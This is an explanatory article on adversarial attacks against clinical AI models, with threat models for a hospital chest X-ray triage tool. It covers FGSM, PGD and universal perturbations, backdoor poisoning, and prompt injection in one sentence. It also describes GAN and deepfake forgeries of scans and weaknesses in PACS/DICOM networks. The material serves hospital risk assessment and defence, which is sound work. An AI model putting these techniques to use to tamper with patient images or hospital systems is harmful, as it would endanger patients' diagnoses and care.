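# Adversarial attacks on clinical AI models, and when a risk finding from one hospital applies at another

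## Clinical AI models, attacks on them, and what a risk finding states

A clinical AI model is a trained computer model whose output informs diagnosis, triage, treatment or the use of hospital resources. Its input may include X-rays or other scans, heart tracings, patient records or doctors' notes. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of labeled examples, and the model applies those numbers to each new patient. The output therefore depends on both the training data and the new patient's data, and someone who can alter either may be able to deliberately make the model fail.

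Adversarial machine learning is the study of such manipulation. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that researchers have shown many of these attacks only in research settings. A hospital that reads about one has to decide whether the result holds for its own patients, scanners, software, staff and workflow.

### From the scanner to the reading queue

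*AI Algorithm Deployment and Utilization* (Erdal, Laugerette and colleagues, 2023) describes how Mayo Clinic Florida connected a commercial chest X-ray model from Siemens Healthineers to a test copy of the hospital's systems. The X-ray machine sent each image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to a router. The router sent one copy to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists open images, and another to a gateway. The gateway removed the patient's identity and forwarded the image to the model, which ran in a cloud outside the hospital. When the result came back, the gateway restored the identity, and a small program at the router turned the result into a message in HL7, the format in which hospital record systems exchange patient data. For a suspected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, with air between the lung and the chest wall), the message carried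 a high priority. The test version of the worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick their next examination, then moved the patient up.

Over five months, 22,885 images from 20 X-ray machines followed this route, and a result was available within three minutes for nearly 98% of them. The model marked a pneumothorax in 836 images. Erdal and colleagues did not compare those marks with radiologists' reports, so their trial does not measure the model's accuracy.

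Other hospitals will have other routes, so each has to map its own. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021) requires the same two formats, and Kämmerer (2026), in *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports*, lists newer profiles for AI workflow and AI results. But many products now entering the market do not support radiology's standards, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *Integrating Imaging Tools Helps Radiology AI Deliver Real Value*.

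An attacker could alter data at several points on the Mayo route, and the point determines who receives the altered version. A change at the X-ray machine, or on the network before the router, reaches both the model and the radiologist. A change between the router and the model reaches only the model. The radiologist still opens a clean copy from the archive, so the alteration doesn't have to be hard to see. A change to the archived image reaches only the radiologist, because the model has already received its copy. An attacker could also edit the result instead of the image, for instance by deleting the priority from the HL7 message, or could have tampered with the manufacturer's training data well before the patient arrived.

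*Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a 2020 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates the likelihood of data being altered in transit and in storage as moderate where a hospital has no protections in place, and the resulting risk of misdiagnosis as high. NIST based these ratings on a laboratory set-up and warns hospitals that their own may differ. The guide does not cover scanners, which each hospital has to assess separately.

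### Attacks at the time of use, on training data, and on confidential information

An evasion attack happens at the time of use: the attacker changes an input so that a finished model gives a wrong output. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the definition for images as

x̂ = x + δ, with f(x̂) ≠ y and d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and f the model. The adversarial perturbation δ is a small change that makes the model err, though a human still sees the same content. The distance d measures how far the altered image x̂ is from the original, usually as the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget ε caps that distance. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by at most 0.01. Attackers typically find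 δ by calculating which small changes move the model's output furthest toward a wrong answer.

Outside the laboratory, attackers may not bother with the calculation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

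In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes training examples, and the model learns something wrong from them. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model fails only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of an X-ray. The model works normally on images without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test will not expose the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker needs control over both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger.

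Some attacks extract information without changing the patient's result. An attacker who can query a model uses its answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, to reconstruct parts of that data, or to copy the model. Models that process language are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text or image and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

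Each of these attacks assumes a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker has no access to its internals. Black-box attackers often train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and use it to build the attack before trying the attack on the real target. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, also sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge, goals and timing. Researchers run white-box attacks mainly to learn how a model performs in the worst case, so a high success rate in these attacks is not an estimate of what an outsider could do.

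### Noise, equipment differences and ordinary hacking

An adversarial perturbation can lower a medical imaging model's performance when random noise of the same size does not. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) showed this on chest X-rays in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They computed perturbations with a budget of 0.01, then randomly shuffled the pixel values of each one and added the shuffled version to the same image. This kept the amount of change the same but altered its arrangement. They scored the models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The intact perturbations cut the average AUC from 0.75 to 0.55 with one attack method and to 0.57 with another, while the shuffled versions left it at 0.75.

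Even without an attack, scanners vary in make, age and settings, and a model may do worse on images unlike those in its training data, called out-of-distribution images. At Mayo, the machines came from three makers, and the software rejected 501 images as unsupported, for reasons that included the image type and the patient's age. Ordinary errors can also change the order in which scans are read. AuntMinnie's *How can AI enhance radiology workflow?* describes a hospital that put suspected strokes at the top of its worklist and occasionally prioritized a false alarm. These errors are unintentional, but an attacker can choose the patient and the direction of the error, so a model's ordinary error rate gives no upper limit on what an attack could do.

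Conventional hacking targets the computers around the model. Locking the archive with ransomware and deleting the priority from an HL7 message are both hacking, and neither exploits a weakness in the model. Hacking can be combined with an adversarial attack, since an intruder may use a stolen password to reach the gateway and perturb images there. Bortsova and colleagues also distinguish adversarial attacks from manipulations that add or remove signs of disease in an image. These manipulations change what the image shows, so they can mislead a radiologist as well as the model.

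### Measures, with ten images

The ten X-rays in this table are invented. The model gives each a score from 0 to 1, and the tool flags a suspected collapsed lung at 0.5 or above.

| Image | Collapsed lung? | Score before attack | Correct? | Score under attack | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | yes | 0.70 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 0.85 | yes | 0.40 | no |
| 3 | yes | 0.75 | yes | 0.30 | no |
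| 4 | yes | 0.45 | no | 0.20 | no |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | no | 0.80 | no |
| 6 | no | 0.40 | yes | 0.65 | no |
| 7 | no | 0.30 | yes | 0.55 | no |
| 8 | no | 0.20 | yes | 0.35 | yes |
| 9 | no | 0.15 | yes | 0.25 | yes |
| 10 | no | 0.05 | yes | 0.10 | yes |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. The attack lowers it from 3 of 4 (75%) to 1 of 4 (25%). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool does not flag, and it falls from 5 of 6 (83%) to 3 of 6 (50%).

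Both figures depend on the threshold of 0.5, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots the share of sick patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged as the threshold moves. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The table contains 24 such pairs. The model ranks 23 of them correctly before the attack, an AUC of 0.96, and 11 under attack, an AUC of 0.46. However, an attack that halved every score in the table would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, even though the tool would no longer flag anyone at the 0.5 threshold.

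Attack success rate is the share of initially correct outputs that the attack turns wrong. Eight outputs were correct and four of them flipped, so the rate is 50%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, here 4 of 10, or 40%. As long as the attack does not accidentally correct an earlier mistake, a simple formula connects the two:

robust accuracy = accuracy before the attack × (1 − attack success rate)

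For the table this gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

A single success rate can also mix two different kinds of error. The attack turned 2 of 3 detected collapsed lungs into misses (67%), but 2 of 5 correct all-clears into false alarms (40%). In triage, a miss leaves an urgent patient in the ordinary queue, while a false alarm moves up a patient who could have waited.

### The five parts of a risk finding

A risk finding is a stated result about an attack. It has five parts, and the chest X-ray result of Bortsova and colleagues supplies all of them:

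- Model version: two common network designs, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, which the researchers trained from random starting values.
- Data: the 25,596 test images of ChestX-Ray14, a collection of frontal chest X-rays, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels.
- Threat model: an attacker who wants any wrong answer, can alter the input only subtly and only at the time of use, cannot query the target, and builds the attack on a surrogate with the same training images.
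- Measure: AUC, averaged over the labels that the models predict.
- Value: a fall from 0.75 to 0.55 or 0.57, depending on the attack method.

By contrast, the sentence "the model can be fooled" leaves out the version, the images, the attacker and the measure. It gives no value and means only that some attack succeeded at least once. No later test could contradict it, and a hospital could not act on it. Such loose statements have been common. When Bortsova and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no published study on the robustness of medical image analysis that had set out an explicit threat model.

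### Two meanings of "transfer", and an invented case

Attack transferability is how well an attack built on one model, the surrogate, works against a different model, the target. Bortsova and colleagues measured it by varying the surrogate. When the surrogate and target shared a network design and training images, the attack lowered the target's AUC on chest X-rays from 0.75 to 0.48. When they shared a design but were trained on different images from the same collection, the AUC fell to 0.56. When the design also differed, it fell to 0.65.

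A risk finding carries over if a result from one site holds at another. This can fail even when the attack itself transfers. If two hospitals run identical copies of a model, an attack built on one copy transfers perfectly to the other, but the finding may not carry over because the second hospital has different scanners or because no outsider can reach its images. Conversely, an attack may transfer poorly between two products even though both are equally weak against attacks built for each of them.

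The worked numbers from here on use an invented case. Hospital B is considering a tool that moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the reading queue. Researchers at hospital A have attacked the tool and report an attack success rate of 60%.

That headline gives a measure and a value. Of every 100 X-rays that the tool had sorted correctly at hospital A, the attack made it misclassify 60. If the tool was right 90% of the time before the attack, its robust accuracy was 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. The headline does not give the share of collapsed lungs that the tool missed. Suppose the tool initially sorted 1,000 X-rays correctly, and 100 of them showed a collapsed lung. The 600 failures could include all 100 of those patients or none of them. The 60% is also not the chance that anyone will attack hospital B. To judge their own risk, B's staff need to know which version of the tool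 A tested, which X-rays it used and what kind of attacker it assumed. They then have to find out whether anyone could alter an image at the same point on its route through B's systems.

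## Finding out who could reach the model, and by which route

Before running any test, hospital B's staff can write a threat model for the triage tool as they would install it. They trace each model input back to its origin and list every person and system that could access it on the way. For each system, they name the people who could control it, because a system has no motive. They then record each person's motive, knowledge of the model, current access, and what that access would let the person change.

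This table does so for hospital B. Its entries are invented, on the assumption that B's X-rays travel by the same route as those at Mayo Clinic Florida.

| Who could touch the X-ray or the result | Motive | Knowledge of the model | Access today | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | An earlier reading | Public description only | The room, not the file | Objects on the body |
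| Radiographer at the X-ray machine | Grudge or bribe | Sees which scans the tool flags | Every image before the router | The image that both model and radiologist receive |
| IT staff, or an intruder with their password | Extortion, or harm to one patient | Can watch inputs and results | Router, gateway and HL7 messages | The model's copy of the image, or the priority |
| Manufacturer's staff | Sabotage, or hiding a fault | Full | The model in the cloud | The model itself, or its results |
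| Outsider on the internet | Extortion | May own a similar product | None, unless B's archive is reachable | Nothing at present |

Filling in the table can show that no potential attacker at the hospital matches the one in a published study. Suppose the researchers at hospital A gave their attacker full knowledge of the tool and the ability to alter the image just before it reached the model. No row in B's table has both. An intruder at the gateway could alter the image but would need to build a surrogate model first. The manufacturer's staff know the tool, but they could change the model instead of the images. For the intruder, B's staff would need a result from a black-box attack, and the 60% may not come from one.

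The table for an insurer's claims model looks very different. The doctor, the clinic's billing staff and any contractor they use prepare the model's inputs, which are billing codes, clinical notes and sometimes images. They have a financial motive and legitimate access, because submitting claims is their job. They don't know the model's internals, but they learn something about it from every approval or denial. They can choose different codes, reword a note or photograph a patient differently.

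With a phone app that judges photographs of moles, the patient controls the camera, the lighting and the angle, and can usually try again until the answer changes. Most patients want a correct answer, but one might want a positive result to get an earlier appointment or support an insurance claim, so motive matters more here than access. The table should also list anyone else who can use the phone, malicious software on it, and the company that runs the app.

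### The argument from billing

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 policy article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, argues that health care is a plausible place for real-world adversarial attacks to begin. Its first reason is that US insurers process billions of medical claims a year, and on each one the provider wants to receive more and the insurer wants to pay less.

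Providers already adjust their claims to suit the systems that screen them. Some practise upcoding, systematically billing for a more expensive service than they delivered. Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as a whole as a $250 billion industry. Other adjustments involve no false statement. The Endocrine Society, a body for hormone specialists, recommended on its website that doctors not bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It suggested billing for the syndrome's component diseases instead, such as high blood pressure.

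Insurers increasingly use machine learning to screen claims, and many now ask for images or text as proof. Finlayson and colleagues predict how a dishonest clinic might respond, using an imagined insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier supports it. The clinic might at first send photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer starts checking that each photograph belongs to the right patient, the clinic could switch to photographs of the patient's own mole with an imperceptible perturbation added.

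Insurers and drug companies, as well as doctors, could gain from manipulating a model's inputs. An earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), describes an insurer that perturbs images of mild diabetic eye disease so that it has to cover fewer operations, and a drug company that perturbs scans in a clinical trial to secure a good result. The *Science* article adds a doctor who words a record so that a risk model will approve a painkiller the patient badly needs.

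All these scenarios are hypothetical. The billing evidence shows that people with a motive already adjust the inputs to automated systems, but not that any of them has computed an adversarial perturbation. Later work adds little. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* also names insurance fraud and favorable trial results as motives, but takes them from an earlier article. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that much of the argument also depends on the US fee-for-service system, in which providers earn more by doing and billing more. A hospital on a fixed budget would have less to gain from each claim.

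### Why not simply falsify the record?

Someone who can alter an image or a claim can often falsify information directly, so computing a perturbation seems unnecessary. For example, a clinic can invent a diagnosis, and an intruder in a record system can delete a result.

An attacker may prefer a perturbed image to a plain forgery because a forgery is easier to catch. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer can detect a swap by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones. In their preprint, Finlayson and colleagues point out that a perturbed image still shows the right patient and passes that check. They add that an attacker can choose borderline cases, on which even specialists disagree, so that a human reviewer cannot confidently say the model's answer is wrong. Billing codes can each be true yet together bring an unusually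 high payment.

Scans forged by simple methods can look fake. In *CT-GAN*, a study of forged CT scans, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested one such method, using software to paste ready-made pictures of real tumors into healthy scans. They showed one radiologist ten of these forgeries mixed with ten genuine cancer scans and asked which were authentic. The radiologist identified all ten forgeries but also rejected three of the genuine scans. Because the test involved only one reader, who was looking for fakes, it shows only that a careful reader can spot this kind of forgery.

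Some people have no access to the record or the model. For example, a clinic that submits photographs to an insurer can't edit the insurer's decision, but it can choose what to submit.

These replies are convincing for the insurer, which has its own checks and receives its inputs from people with a stake in the answer, but much weaker for hospital B. An intruder who controls the router can delete the priority from the HL7 message without knowing anything about the model, and the patient then waits as long as if the model had missed the collapsed lung. B's staff should look at that route before perturbations.

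### Image archives and the DICOM format

Several of the routes in B's table run through the network around the image archive. Mirsky and colleagues mapped a typical network of this kind. An intruder on the archive server can reach every scan, while one on a single radiologist's computer can reach only some. The archive is seldom isolated. Other departments open scans from it, and the assistant who schedules appointments may use a computer that also has internet access.

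Some archives can be reached directly from the internet, often so that radiologists can view scans remotely. A quick search by Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 archive servers of this kind. The 2019 count does not show how many of them a stranger could have accessed, but Mirsky and colleagues also cite a McAfee researcher who had shown how to view and modify a patient's 3D scan through such an archive's web portal.

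A DICOM file can store a digital signature, which would reveal a later change to the image. Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any archive use this feature. Without a signature or another record made at capture, the recipient has no direct way to confirm that the pixels are the ones the scanner produced.

Scans are also vulnerable on their way to the archive. With a hospital's permission, the researchers entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive network. They then scanned a medical dummy and found that the scanner sent the images twice, once without encryption to an internal web viewer and once to the archive. The connection to the archive used an encryption protocol, but the images were still readable. Within ten minutes the researchers had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff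 members.

The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because "it is not common practice". One reason is that older scanners and databases may not support encryption. The test covered one hospital, seven years ago, so B's staff cannot assume that their network has the same weakness. They can find out by checking whether images are readable in the traffic between their X-ray machines and the archive. Checking only for an encryption protocol would not be enough, because the researchers could read the images even on the connection that used one.

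### Scans with altered or invented content

An intruder who reaches the images before the radiologist does can visibly change them to deceive both the radiologist and the model, as *Jekyll* (2021) proposes.

Mirsky and colleagues built such an attack for lung cancer. They used generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of models trained together, where one produces fake images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. One pair learned to fill a gap in a lung scan with a large nodule, a round growth that may be cancer, and another learned to fill it with tissue like that in healthy lungs. The software replaced only a small block of each scan and matched it to the surrounding anatomy and image noise, which the simple pasting method had failed to do.

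Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 complete scans without knowing that any were fake. The set contained 30 scans with added cancer, 30 with cancer removed and 20 unaltered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and found no cancer in 94% of those whose cancer the software had removed. When asked afterward, only one mentioned anything unusual, some noise in a single scan.

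The researchers also tested a lung cancer model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. They state in their summary that it misdiagnosed every tampered patient, but in their detailed counts it still detected cancer in 4 of the 30 patients with removals. In the same counts, the radiologists' failure rate on removals is 90%, slightly below the headline figure. The attack was highly effective by either set of figures, but a hospital reusing the numbers should take them from the counts.

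Warning the radiologists helped more with added cancers than with removed ones. In a second trial of 20 scans, the researchers explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to find the fakes. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer. Each percentage comes from only five patients, each read by three radiologists, so one changed reading would move it by almost seven points.

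The study demonstrated access and deception separately. The hospital test intercepted scans of a dummy, while the radiologists read scans from a public research collection. Nobody altered a real patient's scan and followed it through to a diagnosis.

More recent studies have tested images generated entirely by a model, which take far less skill to make. Tordjman and colleagues published *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* in *Radiology* in March 2026. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* that 17 radiologists from 12 centers in six countries viewed 264 X-rays in the study, half of them fake. ChatGPT generated the fakes in one set, which covered several parts of the body, and RoentGen, a chest X-ray model, generated those in the other.

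The radiologists did not know the purpose of the study when they first assessed the quality of the images in the ChatGPT set and gave diagnoses. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed on their own that some images were artificial, according to the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Once the radiologists knew that the set contained fakes, they told real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. Mean accuracy on the RoentGen images was 70%.

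Fake images from newer generators may be harder to detect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to judge whether chest X-rays showing one of four conditions were real or fake. The radiologists recognized 56% of the fakes that a model had made from a text description alone, but only 34% when the model had also been given a real, normal X-ray to work from. Fakes showing a collapsed lung were the easiest to recognize, but the radiologists still identified only about 42% of those built from a real X-ray.

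Hospital B could not rely on its radiologists to filter out such images. The readers in the study by Wang and colleagues caught 45% of all the fakes and wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. If one X-ray in 10,000 at B were fake, radiologists performing at those rates would have a 45% chance of catching it and would wrongly suspect about 760 real ones. In ordinary work they would not be looking for fakes, so they would suspect far fewer images but probably miss more fakes.

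Neither study tested whether the fakes would fool a triage tool, or whether anyone could insert one into a hospital's archive under a patient's name. An X-ray of an invented chest might also not match the patient's earlier X-rays. An attacker who started from the patient's own image would have a better chance of producing a match, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### The record of real incidents

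Searches up to October 2026 found no documented case of a deliberate attack on a clinical AI model that changed a real patient's care. In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". A 2019 summary of their article by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research. The 2026 studies of fake X-rays measure what radiologists can detect. RSNA's account of the study by Tordjman and colleagues lists fraudulent lawsuits and tampering by hackers as risks but describes no case of either.

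Past fraud and cyberattacks in health care belong in the access column of a threat model because they show that intruders and staff misuse hospital systems, but they are not evidence that anyone has manipulated a model's output. In a 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, a fraud against insurers that did not involve fooling an AI model. Mirsky and colleagues point to numerous attacks on hospitals and clinics in 2018 that exposed data or interrupted services, and cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks in health care to insiders. They also describe a hypothetical form of extortion in which an attacker alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones.

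The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because models also produce false findings without any attacker, and a successful attack could look like one of these ordinary mistakes. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, cites a test in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, described findings that were not in the image 258 times across 412 responses. Few hospitals would think to check for tampering, and to tell it from error they would need a trustworthy copy of the original image to compare with the one the model received.

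Hospital B therefore has no attack rate to multiply by the 60%. Its staff can still rank the rows of their table by how easily each person could reach the image or the result today, and by how much knowledge the attack would take.

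## Assessing small perturbations of medical images

An intruder at hospital B's gateway could alter the triage tool's copy of an X-ray, but would first have to work out which pixels to change. Researchers treat this as an optimization problem, which Dong and colleagues write as

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small, while the attacker adjusts the pixels, within the perturbation budget ε, to make it large. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand. The two are equivalent for a tool with only two answers, such as "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung".

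### One step, and why small changes add up

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds an approximate solution in a single step:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The gradient ∇L lists, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry. It brightens a pixel by the full ε if that raises the loss, and otherwise darkens it by ε.

A simplified version of B's tool shows why this works. Suppose the tool multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the results into a raw score s, and converts the score into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the attack can shift the score by

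0.01 × 50,176 × 0.001 ≈ 0.50

An X-ray with a raw score of +0.3 has a 57% probability of showing a collapsed lung, so the tool flags it. An attack that changes no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range lowers the score to −0.2, or 45%, so the X-ray stays in the ordinary queue.

Random noise would not have this effect, because most of the pixel changes would cancel each other out. If every pixel moved by 0.01 in a random direction and the weights were of equal size, the typical shift would be about 0.002. This fits the chest X-ray experiment by Bortsova and colleagues, in which shuffled perturbations did not change the AUC.

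The same arithmetic also limits the attack. An attack on an X-ray with a raw score of 3, or 95%, would need a budget of about 0.06. A change that large might deter an attacker at the X-ray machine, but it would not deter an intruder at the gateway, because the radiologist never sees the copy the intruder alters.

Dong and colleagues cite an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that real networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly. Ilyas and colleagues later offered another explanation, that models learn patterns which help predict the label but can be reversed by tiny changes. The two explanations are compatible. If the second is right, part of the weakness comes from the data, which would help explain why an attack built on one model often works on another.

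### Repeated steps, AutoAttack and universal perturbations

In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may go in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones instead. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the style of FGSM, and recalculates the gradient. If a step moves any pixel beyond the budget, PGD brings that pixel back to the limit:

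x̂(t+1) = Π[x̂(t) + α · sign(∇L)]

Here α is the step size and Π is the operation that brings pixels back within the budget.

A model can resist FGSM but fail under PGD. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested a model that detects malaria in microscope images of blood cells. They had compressed it to run on small portable devices, and it was 97.9% accurate on unaltered images. It held up against FGSM, but white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. When the researchers built the attack on a surrogate model instead, accuracy was 81%.

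Hasan and colleagues explain that irregularities in the loss can make a one-step attack fail without making the model any safer, a problem known as gradient masking. The gradient at the starting image points in a direction that doesn't help the attack, even though damaging perturbations exist nearby. If a manufacturer reports only an FGSM test, B's staff can't conclude from it that the tool is robust.

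PGD can also fail, for example if the tester chooses too few steps. AutoAttack, a standard test suite, depends less on any one method or on the tester's settings. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as safe only if the model withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so gradient masking does not stop it.

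FGSM and PGD calculate a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on a large share of images. Dong and colleagues describe work by Hirano and colleagues, who made such patterns for chest X-rays, skin images and cross-sectional scans of the retina. Untargeted patterns transferred to other models better than targeted ones. An intruder at hospital B could prepare a universal perturbation in advance and add it to every X-ray passing through the gateway, rather than calculating a new one for each.

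### Results on skin, eye, chest, and brain images

Early studies, using networks that are now old, showed that these attacks work on medical images. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, trained three networks to sort skin lesions into ten types, using a library of 1,300 images. They built the attacks on separately trained models, so this was a black-box test. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, on images altered to a similar degree by random noise, and on attacked images, averaged over three attack methods.

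| Network | Unaltered | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 71% | 69% | 64% |
| InceptionV4 | 81% | 76% | 63% |
| MobileNet | 80% | 65% | 56% |

The attack methods differed widely in their effect, which the averages do not show. FGSM reduced MobileNet's accuracy to between 21% and 34%, depending on the surrogate, while the other two methods left it at 66% or more. InceptionV3 was the least accurate network on unaltered images but the most accurate under attack, so a buyer who compared only ordinary accuracy would have ranked it last. Paschali and colleagues give no perturbation budget, which makes their figures hard to compare with later ones.

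White-box attacks produced much larger falls. In a 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues attacked models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. For *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues collected data for the same three tasks in the same way. They used ResNet-50, a common network design, and a budget of 1/255 (about 0.004), which is one brightness level in an ordinary 256-level image file.

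| Images and task | Accuracy before attack | AUC before attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0.82 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-ray, collapsed lung | 94.0% | 0.61 | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin, melanoma | 87.6% | 0.79 | 30.0% | 0.4% |

The X-ray row concerns the same condition as hospital B's tool, but the model's AUC was 0.61, only slightly better than chance, before the attack. It probably reached 94% accuracy because most of the X-rays were clear and it seldom flagged anyone. The result shows that PGD can flip such a model's predictions, but it is weak evidence about a product that reliably distinguishes patients with the condition from those without it.

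The perturbation budget may also be smaller than it looks, because Ma and colleagues scaled their pixels from −1 to 1. If they applied the budget on that scale, it equals only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. B's staff would have to settle details like this before comparing two studies.

Models that read CT scans are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 1,486 brain CT scans from one hospital to identify which of four conditions had caused a bleed. White-box attacks with a budget of 1/256 succeeded 100% of the time. For lung CT, Hasan and colleagues cite a study by Yinusa and Faezipour in which PGD lowered a model's accuracy from 98.9% to 4%.

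### Newer attacks on lesions and whole images

Some recent attacks change only the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to find the lesion and a second model to generate a perturbation for that area alone. They tested the attack on skin and retinal images, with four network designs that served in turn as surrogate and target. The average success rate was 90% for grading diabetic eye disease into five levels. When they reduced each task to two classes, it was 89% on retinal images but only 37% on skin images.

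Those averages include cases where the surrogate and the target were the same model, so they overstate what an outsider could achieve. The paper also gives the perturbation budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. A change of a tenth of the brightness range is much easier to see than a change of a hundredth, so readers cannot tell from the figures how well the attack works at a given level of visibility.

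Other attacks don't limit how much the pixels can change. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. The model rebuilt each X-ray guided by a short text prompt, and the attack adjusted the prompt until the classifier gave a wrong answer. This requires white-box access to the classifier. The table shows AUC for detecting atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air.

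| Network | No attack | PGD | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The rebuilt X-rays also looked more like the originals than the PGD versions did, scoring 0.91 compared with 0.81 on a similarity index where 1 means identical.

The diffusion attack's lead over PGD might have been much smaller if PGD had been better tuned. PGD left visible patterns on the X-rays but barely affected two of the three networks, whereas Ma and colleagues reduced a similar network's accuracy to 0% with a change of one brightness level per pixel.

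An attack that rebuilds the whole image might also change what the image shows, and a different model output would then not be an error. Pal and colleagues therefore asked a clinician to compare the images. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of the images in a second test covering many diseases. The model may have been right to change its answer on some of the other images in the second test. The researchers call this an initial check and say that several radiologists should repeat it.

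### Attacks on the outlines of organs and tumors

Segmentation models outline organs or tumors, and clinicians use such outlines to plan radiotherapy and other treatments. A wrong outline can therefore do harm even when the diagnosis is correct. Researchers usually score these models by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

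Paschali and colleagues also attacked models that outline structures in brain MRI scans. They tested on about a fifth of their 27 scans, so the results come from five or six brains. The attacker supplies a false outline, and the method changes the image until the model draws something close to it. Averaged over all attacks, the Dice score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a UNet and from 0.86 to 0.67 for a DenseNet. Random noise of comparable strength lowered the scores only to 0.76 and 0.85.

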